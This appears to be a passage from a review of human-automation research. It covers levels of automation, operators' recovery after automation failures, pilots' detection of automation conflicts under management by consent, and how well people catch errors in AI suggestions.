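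The experiment counts against the idea that giving people more to decide always makes them better informed, because deciding takes time away from looking when time is short. It does not refute the out-of-the-loop problem, especially since recovery after a failure followed a different pattern.

The improvement was also limited to comprehension. Students at level 6 were not significantly better at predicting what would happen next, which is the part of awareness that matters most for an override. Their better understanding also did not lead them to handle more boxes than students at level 5. This may be because they rarely used what they knew, or because the computer's orders needed little correction.

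### How much the null result can show

A null result is one in which researchers find no significant difference. It may mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

Suppose the comparison of levels 5 and 6 rested on six independent trials at each level. The two averages would then have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If the standard deviation was 10 boxes, students at one level would have to handle about 18 more boxes on average than students at the other. A difference of 5 boxes could matter a great deal to an employer, but the test would miss it about seven times out of eight.

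The real analysis may have been somewhat more sensitive, because analysing ten levels together gives a better estimate of the normal spread of scores. But two trials by the same student are not independent, so they provide less information than trials by two students. Either way, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate advantage for level 5 or level 6.

The null result is still somewhat informative, because Endsley and Kaber did detect effects of who implemented the order and who generated the options with the same thirty students. They also found no significant difference between levels 7 and 9, a second test of selection. If selection mattered as much as implementation in this task, at least one of these tests would probably have shown some sign of it. *Level of automation effects* describes performance as only slightly better when the computer selected. This suggests that selection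 probably affected the number of boxes handled less than the other two functions did, and its effect may have been anywhere from zero to moderate.

The task also gave the students little chance to improve results by overriding the computer. In the four-task example, the operator improved on the computer's order by knowing that task C would take longer than the computer assumed. Nothing in Kaber and Endsley's description suggests that the students had private knowledge of this kind. They could beat the computer only by reasoning better about the same boxes, under time pressure and with little experience of the game. The null result is therefore weak evidence about a hospital or control room where the staff know things that the computer doesn't.

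### Switching the automation on and off

Kaber's 1996 doctoral dissertation added a second variable, the share of time the automation was running, which made it a study of adaptive automation. In the form of adaptive automation that O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission research letter, conditions such as poor performance trigger each change in the division of work. Kaber's simpler system followed a preset schedule, regardless of what the operator was doing.

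*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment in which thirty people played the box-clearing game while also monitoring a gauge. Kaber used five of the ten levels: batch processing, shared control, blended decision making, supervisory control and full automation. The automation was active for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time, and people worked manually for the rest.

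The gauge made the experiment more like real work, in which operators rarely have only one thing to watch. It also measured spare attention without relying on people's own ratings, because someone fully occupied with the boxes will miss movements of the gauge.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that the two variables affected different things.

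| Measure | Variable with the main influence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the boxes | Level of automation | Best with low-level automation (batch processing) |
| Situation awareness | Level of automation | Higher at intermediate levels |
| Workload ratings | Share of time automated | Lower with longer automation |
| Gauge monitoring | Share of time automated | Better with longer automation |

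Batch processing gave the best overall performance, ahead of blended decision making. Kaber and Endsley reported higher situation awareness at the intermediate levels, and blended decision making is in the middle of the five levels. But people at these levels did not perform better or have a lower workload. Similarly, in the first experiment, people at level 6 understood more than people at level 5 but handled no more boxes.

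The workload results of the two experiments are less consistent. In the first, workload was lower when the computer selected. In the second, workload depended little on the level and more on how long the automation ran. This may be because watching the gauge took up whatever attention the automation freed, so people felt equally busy at every level. The second experiment gives designers a reason not to expect level 6 to relieve an operator who has other duties, unless the automation runs much of the time.

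The results for awareness under full automation also differ. In the first experiment, full automation was in the better group. In the second, low to intermediate automation improved both awareness and performance compared with full automation and with manual control, according to a later account by Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*. This is much closer to what the theory of intermediate levels predicts. The gauge is again a likely reason for the difference, because it gave people who had handed over the boxes completely something else to look at, whereas in the first experiment they could only watch the boxes. If that is right, high automation keeps people informed only as long as nothing competes for their attention.

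Among the levels of automation, batch processing produced the best overall performance, and among the schedules, running automation all the time did. But batch processing did not do best when it ran all the time, so designers could not simply combine the best level with the best schedule. Kaber and Endsley concluded that intermediate levels and adaptive automation each have benefits, but that these benefits are not additive.

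The dissertation cannot show what sharing the selection contributes. Kaber and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that its experiments had automated planning and decision making together with other functions, so it was impossible to establish their separate effects. In the table of levels, shared control and blended decision making differ in both who selects and who implements, while blended decision making and supervisory control differ in both who generates and who selects. Of the five levels tested, only supervisory control and full automation differ in a single function, monitoring. Decision support, the natural comparison for blended decision making, was not tested.

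### Later experiments

Kaber and colleagues separated the functions by turning the game into a simple air traffic control simulation and automating one kind of work at a time. The computer could gather information, analyse it, help with decisions or carry out actions. They recruited 47 students and used seven of them in a pilot study. The students again monitored a gauge alongside the main task.

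When automation switched on and off, people coped better if it gathered information or carried out actions than if it analysed information or helped with decisions. This fits the first experiment, in which the computer helped most by carrying out the work. It also suggests that switching decision aids on and off poses a particular difficulty, because people can use a readout as soon as it appears but have to work out how a recommendation relates to their own plan.

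Switching can still be worthwhile if it happens at the right moments. Kaber and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Brian Hilburn and others in which experienced air traffic controllers used a program that planned descents and advised on conflicts between aircraft. The controllers worked without it, with it all the time, or with it only in heavy traffic. Mental workload rose least when the program came on only in heavy traffic. Kaber's dissertation could not have shown this benefit, because its schedules were fixed regardless of how busy people were.

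*Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) returned to situation awareness in a smaller experiment. Eight people worked with the air traffic simulation under manual control and each of the four kinds of automation. Automation switched on when a person's gauge monitoring became poor, which the researchers took as a sign of overload, and switched off when monitoring improved. Each person completed two trials in every mode, with three freezes per trial.

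Perry and colleagues expected a different result from the one in the box-clearing game because their simulation was more complex, and they found one. People perceived the situation significantly better when the computer gathered information for them than in any other mode (F(4,227) = 3.78, p = 0.005). F compares the variation between modes with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the mode made no difference. The decision aid had no such advantage, although computer help with decisions had improved awareness in the earlier experiments. Comprehension was slightly higher when people worked manually than with automation, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062).

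These figures come from 240 freezes but only eight people, so they are weak evidence about operators in general, but they raise the possibility that the awareness benefit of computer selection depends on the display. In the box-clearing game, letting the computer select gave people more time to look at the boxes. In the air traffic simulation, the decision aid added conflict warnings and recommendations that people had to read. People also monitored the gauges less well with the decision aid and the analysis aid, which suggests that both aids made them busier. They allowed more conflicts between aircraft with the decision aid than with the analysis aid. Perry and colleagues thought that people may have waited for the decision aid to warn them before thinking about what to do.

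None of these later experiments repeated the comparison between decision support (level 5) and blended decision making (level 6), and there appears to be no published replication of it. The decision aid in the air traffic simulation only recommended changes, and the controller still had to issue them, so the computer never carried out its own choice after a person approved it. A useful replication would need many more people per level, a record of points earned as well as boxes handled, and a count of how often people replaced the computer's order with their own.

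## Can the operator take over when the computer fails?

Operators usually can take over, but in several experiments they worked more slowly or less well after the computer had been doing the job. It is less clear whether approving choices instead of making them causes this loss. Blended decision making was not among the worst levels of automation in Endsley and Kaber's failure trials, and the closest later test of a computer that waits for approval found only a small loss.

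Even a short delay in taking over can lose points. In the first example in this report, box B takes 3 seconds, expires after 6 seconds and is worth 20 points. Box C takes 5 seconds, expires after 10 seconds and is worth 15 points. The operator approves the sequence B, C, and the computer breaks down at second 2, with one second of work left on B. Suppose the operator can work as fast as the computer and continue where it stopped. If the operator takes over 1 second after the breakdown, both boxes can still be finished in time, for all 35 points. After 2.5 seconds, there is time for only one box, and B is the better choice because it earns 20 points. After 4 seconds, it is too late to finish either box.

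### How approving could weaken a takeover

According to Endsley, people who are out of the loop find it harder to detect that something has failed and to understand the system's state. Once they have done both, they still have to do the work by hand. Approving the computer's choices could interfere with each of these tasks in a different way.

One possible cause is that approving a processing order takes less thought than choosing one. Kaber and Endsley argue that people in this passive role understand the process less well when they have to step in. Memory research gives some support to this idea, because people tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read.

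People who do not do the work themselves also get less feedback from it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance, so the pilot did not feel it. Once the autopilot was off, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Lack of practice takes longer to affect performance. An operator who has spent a year approving the computer's processing orders may know which task should come next but still be clumsy at doing it. Short laboratory sessions can barely test this, and researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of giving up manual control.

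The last cause is attention to future tasks, and it affects active operators too. Someone who has just lined up five tasks may already be thinking about the sixth when the computer stalls on the second. Giving this operator more planning would not help and might make the problem worse.

### Recovery in the box-clearing game

In the failure trials, Kaber and Endsley measured how long the students took to regain control and how many boxes they then handled by hand. Students recovered better from levels of automation at which they had taken part in implementation, for example by picking boxes one at a time. *Level of automation effects* likewise reports that automating implementation, which helped considerably in normal operation, hurt recovery after a failure.

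Recovery was worse after level 3 (batch processing) and level 8 (automated decision making). Kaber and Endsley attributed this to queuing, which allowed the students to concentrate on boxes further down the line and ignore what was happening at that moment, including the computer's failure.

In blended decision making (level 6), the computer implements the order, so the general finding about implementation suggests that recovery would be worse. But Kaber and Endsley do not name level 6 among the levels with worse recovery, nor do they name levels 5, 7, 9 and 10, where the computer also does all the implementing. Loss of implementation therefore cannot be the whole explanation for worse recovery. Passivity cannot be either, because students at level 10 only watched and should have had the most trouble.

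The queuing explanation fits level 3 better than level 8, because at level 3 the student decides the whole sequence and hands it over, while at level 8 the computer selects it. The student can still suggest options at level 8, though, and may be thinking ahead for that reason.

If queuing is the problem, recovery at level 6 may depend on whether the operator approves or overrides the computer's order. An operator who rejects the order and enters a new sequence does much the same thing as a student at level 3. One who approves it has planned less and may have more attention left for the box in progress. Frequent overriding could then slow recovery, the opposite of what the theory of intermediate levels would predict. An experiment could test this by stopping the computer after approved and overridden sequences and comparing the delays.

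Students at level 8 were in the group with better understanding, yet they were among the slowest to recover. An operator can know the state of the boxes without noticing that the computer has stopped working on them.

These were fairly easy failures. The computer stopped completely three times in ten minutes, so nobody can have been very surprised after the first time. At work, an operator may see one failure in several years.

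### A route adviser that failed

The results of an earlier experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, published in 1995, were closer to what the theory predicts. People chose routes in a simulated car navigation task with help from an expert system. The five conditions were the levels of Endsley's 1987 scheme: no help, decision support, consensual automation, monitored automation and full automation. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide without it.

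People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They also understood the situation less well, although they had taken in the basic facts about as well. The loss of awareness was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

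The consensual level, like blended decision making, requires the operator's approval, so this is some evidence that approving prepares operators better for a takeover than watching does. It does not show that approving prepares them as well as choosing does.

Full automation left people least able to take over in the navigation task, but it was not among the worst levels of automation in the box-clearing game. The nature of the manual work may explain the difference. Choosing a route takes thought, so someone who has not been thinking about routes has to start from the beginning. Clearing boxes mostly requires looking at the screen and acting, so a student who has been watching can start at once.

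### After two hours of approving repairs

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran the closest later test of management by consent, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits. When a fault set off the alarm, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which a person or a machine had to keep the affected system under control.

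One group of 14 did all of this by hand. The other three groups, also of 14, each had a different aid:

- The first aid diagnosed the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The second also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out.
- The third proposed a diagnosis and a plan and, if the student confirmed them, carried out the whole plan itself.

The session had five 40-minute blocks, each with six matched faults. Everyone worked manually in the first and last blocks. The aids were available in the middle three, where they misdiagnosed only one fault, which was additional to the matched ones. Comparing the first block with the last shows how two hours with an aid affected manual performance.

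The approval group diagnosed faults as well as the other groups. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly in any of the three aided groups, and all three found faults faster, probably through practice. But between the first block and the last, the groups with the first two aids became considerably better at controlling the oxygen level during a fault, while the approval group became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak. To test the difference, they pooled the other two groups and compared them with the approval group (F(1,38) = 4.46, p < 0.05). Reported workload also rose most in the approval group when the aid was removed.

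The approval group may have fallen behind because they had less practice at manual control. During the three aided blocks, students with the first two aids had to control the affected system by hand through 18 correctly diagnosed faults, while the third aid did this for the approval group. These students fell behind in the work the computer had done for them but kept up in diagnosis, which they still had to check before confirming. If lack of practice is the cause, the loss came from not carrying out the repairs and had little to do with approving them. Separating the two effects would require a fourth aid that let students select the plan themselves and then carried it out.

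The test also covered only part of the takeover problem, because the last block began after a short break and nobody had to notice a failure or work out what the computer had been doing. It is a good test of whether people keep their skill, but it doesn't show how they cope with an unexpected failure.

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used a similar task but had the opposite result. In 2002, Bernd Lorenz and others compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People were better at returning to manual work after using the second aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the time pressure differed between the two aids, and practice had a strong effect, so the result is hard to interpret.

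### What 18 experiments add up to

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when the computer does more within one stage of a task or takes on later stages as well. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, and counted conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly.

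The life-support experiment shows how this works. Three aids make three pairs. In manual performance after the aid was gone, the first two aids tied and the third was worse than both. Two pairs therefore run against the ranking by automation, none runs with it, and one is tied:

tau = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82

This number looks large for an effect that its discoverers called weak. Tau depends only on the order of the conditions, so a tiny but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one.

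With more automation, performance tended to be better while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51 over 16 experiments), but manual performance after it stopped tended to be worse (−0.34 over nine experiments, p = 0.03). Situation awareness also tended to be lower (−0.29 over 11 experiments). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

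The averages hide large differences between the experiments, including those most relevant to blended decision making.

| Experiment | While automation worked | After it stopped | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car navigation (1995) | – | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Box-clearing game (1999) | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Telerobot (2000) | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Box-clearing game with gauge (2004) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.26 |
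| Spacecraft life support (2012) | 0.91 | −0.82 | −0.71 |

The navigation result is a tau of −0.84, which five conditions give when three of them tie. This suggests that manual work came out best and full automation worst, with no significant difference between decision support, the consensual level and the monitored level. Whether people chose, approved or could only veto therefore seems to have made little difference to recovery in that experiment.

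Kaber, Onal and Endsley simulated a remotely controlled robot. More automation correlated with lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and somewhat worse manual performance after a failure. The correlation was across all levels of automation, so it supports the general trade-off but does not show where an approval-based level would fall.

Both box-clearing experiments included blended decision making, and neither showed an overall relation between the degree of automation and recovery. But in the first, recovery was still worse after one fairly low level of automation and one fairly high one. A correlation that measures a steady rise or fall will miss this pattern. In the second, Kaber and Endsley had people switch between automated and manual work on a schedule, which may have kept them in practice.

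Onnasch and colleagues placed the main risk at the point where automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six contributed a result for manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. In one of them, the life-support experiment, the aid that selected actions did no more harm than the aid that only diagnosed faults. Manual performance suffered when the computer also carried out the actions.

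This agrees with Endsley and Kaber's finding about implementation. The boundary is a poor argument against blended decision making in particular, because the computer proposes and carries out actions at both level 5 and level 6, which puts both levels on the riskier side. The meta-analysis recommends that people keep some part in both selecting and implementing actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern. Blended decision making gives the operator a part in selecting actions but not in implementing them.

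### Do the results hold for experts?

The tasks in most of these experiments were much simpler than running a power plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews used computerised procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a fault occurred in the plant, such as a valve failing to close.

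Crews with more automation did not handle these faults significantly worse, and they scored better on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the model, because the valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis. A working computer that helps people manage faults could well improve how they do it. The model is about what happens when people lose that help or the computer gets something wrong.

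This objection is serious if the question is whether an operator can replace the computer, because nobody in the simulator had to. But the experiment did test how crews respond when equipment breaks while the automation keeps working, which plants have to prepare for. It gave no sign that automated procedures make crews worse at handling such failures.

Wickens and colleagues also criticise the awareness measure, in which operators were asked how important various plant readings were in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. People can misjudge their own awareness, but experts who feel that they are losing touch with a plant may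 be noticing something that one short scenario does not reveal.

The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal operation with losses in failure. It also had only eight crews in each condition. If the same eight crews used two versions of the procedures, the average difference between versions would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the eight crews' differences for an 80% chance of detecting it. A loss that matters to a plant manager could easily be smaller than that.

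In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning corrected what they regarded as a misrepresentation of their work, answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion about complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open, which seems right. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that the trade-off occurs in simple simulations with novices. The nuclear study shows that the trade-off does not always appear when experts use more automation, but it cannot show that experts avoid it when the automation itself fails.

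### Failures that are not clean stops

Accidents suggest that pilots have this problem as well as students. Gawron's 2019 list of automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents has 26 entries, and 58% of them involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. The list leaves out flights on which the crew took over without trouble, so we can't use it to estimate how often takeovers fail. Failures on the list are often messier than those in the laboratory. In 61% of the cases, complex automation did something that the crew did not expect or that did not suit the situation, which is quite different from switching off.

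Under blended decision making, if the computer stops proposing processing orders, the operator will probably notice soon because there is no proposal to approve. If the computer stops implementing an order that the operator has already approved, the operator may believe the work is under way and turn to something else. A display that shows progress on the current task would help more with this second failure than changing who selects the order.

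Some designs rely on the computer to detect when it cannot handle a case and alert the operator. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) questions the assumption that systems will hand control to people in unusual cases. If the computer does not detect that a case is unusual, that handover will not be triggered.

Planned handovers are easier to study and remain an active subject in aviation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) examined how handovers and the automation's transparency affect workload, situation awareness and trust. In a planned handover, the automation is still working and can show the operator what it was doing, but after a breakdown the operator may have to work this out from the state of the tasks. If the computer keeps running but proposes a bad processing order, the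 operator will take over only if they notice the mistake.

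## Do operators notice a bad choice before they approve it?

Operators often fail to notice a bad choice before they approve it. In the closest test of management by consent, airline pilots frequently approved actions they should have stopped. In recent experiments with AI suggestions, people accepted roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the errors, depending largely on the kind of error and on what the screen required them to do. People also reject good suggestions, so making operators more suspicious does not necessarily improve their decisions.

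### What a competent approval requires

In the four-task example, the computer proposes B-C-D, and the operator knows that task C will take 5 minutes instead of 4. To judge the proposal, the operator needs an expectation to compare it with. C is due at minute 7, so it has to start by minute 2. The operator also has to see that the proposal starts C at minute 3, which would make it a minute late. The operator then needs enough time to enter A-C-D before work starts.

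If any of these steps fails, the operator may approve the bad order. An operator who hasn't worked out when C must start has nothing to compare the proposal with, however clearly the screen shows it. An operator who has worked it out may still approve B-C-D if the screen lists the tasks without their starting times.

A good display can partly make up for a missing expectation. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) describes two ways pilots detect conflicts with their automation. They may know where to look because of what they expect, or feedback from the automation may draw their attention to something they were not looking for. If the screen marks C in red because it has no time to spare, an operator who wasn't thinking about C may stop and check. But the screen cannot show that C will be late, because the computer has the wrong figure for C.

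### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions such as an altitude to descend to), and the pilots had to decide whether to let the aircraft's automation carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that a careful pilot should have caught.

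There were two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, something is wrong with the clearance itself. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes both kinds in more detail. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for a processing order.

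| Conflict | In the cockpit | In a processing order |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | Clearance clashes with other flight constraints or regulations | Order breaks a safety rule |
| Impossible goal | Clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft | Order includes a task that has already expired |
| Automation does less than expected | Part of the clearance is missing from its actions | A task the operator asked for is missing |
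| Automation does more than expected | It also changes something else | It also drops another task |
| Automation acts differently | It uses an unexpected or undesirable method | It splits a task that should run without a break |

The pilots often missed the conflicts and so failed to stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

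Goal conflicts may be easier to notice because the evidence is in the clearance. A pilot at 10,000 feet only has to know the aircraft's altitude to see that an instruction to descend to 12,000 makes no sense. To catch an implementation conflict before it happens, the pilot has to know how the automation will carry out the clearance, which is much harder to read off a screen.

According to Olson's dissertation, trust also affected detection. Pilots did worse when they had high trust in air traffic control, presumably because they saw less need to check its instructions. They also did worse when they had low trust in the automation, which is surprising, since distrust should make people check more. Perhaps pilots who distrust automation use it less and so have a poorer idea of what it will do.

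The pilots all worked under management by consent, so the experiment does not show whether they would have caught more conflicts by making the choices themselves. A comparison in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) suggests that doing more of the work can help. In a 1999 simulator study, one system loaded clearances automatically into the flight computer and the autopilot. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot that was working correctly. Entering an altitude by hand probably helps because it makes a pilot read the number.

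### Why extra actions are so hard to notice

Pilots used to scan all their instruments routinely. In highly automated cockpits, Olson explains, they tend to check particular indications to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. This saves time, and it works well when the automation does too little, because the pilot looks for a change and does not find it. But if the automation makes the expected change and an unexpected one, the check succeeds and the pilot has no reason to keep looking.

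Some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. The designers assumed that a new runway would often mean landing from the opposite direction, which would require a new descent plan. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they don't expect it and so don't check for it.

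The same thing could easily happen with a processing order. Suppose C really takes 4 minutes, and the operator tells the computer to do C first. B takes 3 minutes and is due at minute 6, so it can no longer finish on time, and the computer proposes C-D. The operator checks that C is at the front and approves. The request has reduced the result from 35 points to 23, but the operator may not notice that B is missing.

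A display that showed "B dropped" would address this directly, because the operator would not have to guess what else had changed. Having the information available somewhere is less effective. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Flight computers also show only a small part of their data at a time, so pilots have to know what to look for and where to find it.

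Replacing text with pictures is less certain to help. Olson and Sarter varied whether pilots saw a graphic or a text display, but the dissertation does not list this among the main factors behind poor detection. A picture of the planned descent would have to make a deleted restriction conspicuous, because pilots could miss a restriction that was simply left out of the drawing, just as they could with text.

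Time pressure makes operators more dependent on their expectations. Olson reviews decision research in which people with little time used less information, treated it more superficially and tended to stick with one strategy. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crew approaching Cali, Colombia, was in a hurry after accepting an unexpected change of approach. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were going the wrong way, and the aircraft crashed into high ground.

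### Schedules, diagnoses and missing facts

Research on factory scheduling comes closer to the choice of a processing order. Software often draws up the order in which a factory will handle its jobs, and people change it when necessary. *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency* (Cegarra and Hoc, 2008) examines how the software affects the quality of these changes. Complacency here means adopting a machine's proposal without questioning it, which even experts who know the machine's limits may do.

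Cegarra and Hoc distinguished between understanding the result and understanding the algorithm. A result is comprehensible if the software presents the schedule the way a human scheduler expects to read it. Comprehensible results were necessary for good production performance and for limiting complacency. Trying to understand the algorithm led to poor performance because it took so much effort.

An operator could plausibly notice a bad order without being able to follow how the program chose it. Ten tasks can go in 3,628,800 different orders, so nobody can follow a program's search through them while the tasks are waiting. But checking whether each task in the proposed order finishes before its deadline takes only ten comparisons. A familiar layout may also make an odd schedule stand out, as a misspelling does to someone who knows the word.

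The display could also show the second-best order, A-C-D, next to B-C-D, so that the operator can see how close the decision was. But the second order adds reading time, and it may contain the same error as the first. If the second-best order had also finished C at minute 7, showing it would have made the proposal look safer than it was. The experiments on approval described here did not isolate the effect of showing a second-best order, so the case for it rests mainly on this reasoning.

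Some systems show how confident the computer is. Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a communications network. A computer then proposed one diagnosis with a probability attached, and the person could inspect data about the network before accepting or rejecting it. When the stated probability was higher, people looked at less of the data and accepted the diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong.

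It makes sense to check less when an accurate computer is confident, because checking takes time. But a computer's confidence reflects only the uncertainties its designers included. It could give B-C-D a confidence of 99% because it treats the length of C as known. Operators would then be less likely to check in a case where they have something to add. Olson describes a similar failure with a flight planning aid, in which pilots often followed suggestions that were risky because the aid did not account for where bad weather was heading.

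A computer's good record can have the same effect as a high confidence figure. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments in which people controlled a simulated aircraft and also watched for engine malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they did the engine task manually but less than 40% when they monitored automation that did it. In another experiment by the same researchers, people detected fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. The participants did not have to approve anything, so the percentages do not apply directly to blended decision making. But an operator who has approved a hundred good orders in a row has a similar reason to stop checking them.

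### How many AI errors do people catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without checking it enough, or to miss what the computer fails to flag. It can lead to errors of commission, such as approving B-C-D, and errors of omission, such as not noticing that the computer has left an urgent task off its list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

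Some experiments measure the bias by how often people agree with the computer, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does for parole decisions. This measure also counts agreement with correct recommendations, which is not an error. Experiments that deliberately include wrong recommendations better show whether operators notice a bad choice before they approve it.

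In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one.

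Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. This is very close to the difference between a veto and an override. People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same as the other group's (68% against 66%). The effect was small, but it suggests that operators at level 6 will object less often if they have to enter a complete new order each time. Letting them pick a replacement from a list with one press would reduce that effort.

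The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when seeing the error required understanding the reporting rules. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a particular rule, and accuracy on it was 21%. An operator deciding whether to approve B-C-D faces the harder kind of error, because the order is consistent with everything on the screen.

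Beck and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, although a larger bonus might have. Showing people three wrong figures at the start, which might have taught them to be careful, did not help either. People spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the errors did not generally slow them down.

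Participants with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate. They missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Olson found the opposite for pilots who distrusted their automation, and the task may explain the difference. The table below each emissions figure contained all the evidence about it, so sceptical participants only had to check the table. Pilots also had to know how the automation behaved, and being sceptical does not provide that knowledge.

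Online workers who have no stake in the result may check less carefully than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. The studies that did find the bias in experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it. Expertise evidently helps but does not fully protect operators, since Olson and Sarter's participants were qualified 757 pilots flying descents.

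### Making people think before they approve

Requiring a written reason can reduce errors considerably. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Four suggestions were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to be flawed, for instance by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a brief justification for each decision.

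| | Accept or reject only | With written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 | 64 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who wrote justifications accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to reject. This is a better result than Beck and colleagues got from requiring a correct figure, probably because the students had to write a sentence whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so accepting saved them no work. In the emissions experiment, only rejecting took extra effort.

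Dividing an approval into smaller parts seems to have much less effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one at a time. Requiring operators to approve each task in an order separately might therefore add presses without making them think much more.

Even with justifications, students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were shallow. Some wrote only "worth adding" or repeated the suggestion's promised benefits. One defended a suggestion whose references did not exist by arguing that extra evidence is always nice. Some students correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but gave "Not really necessary" as their reason, so they may not have checked much.

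Justifications also take time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from 120.5 to 296.6 seconds, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. That may be acceptable for a surgery schedule but would be impossible in the box-clearing game, where boxes expire within seconds. An operator who has to justify dozens of decisions an hour would probably reuse the same phrases.

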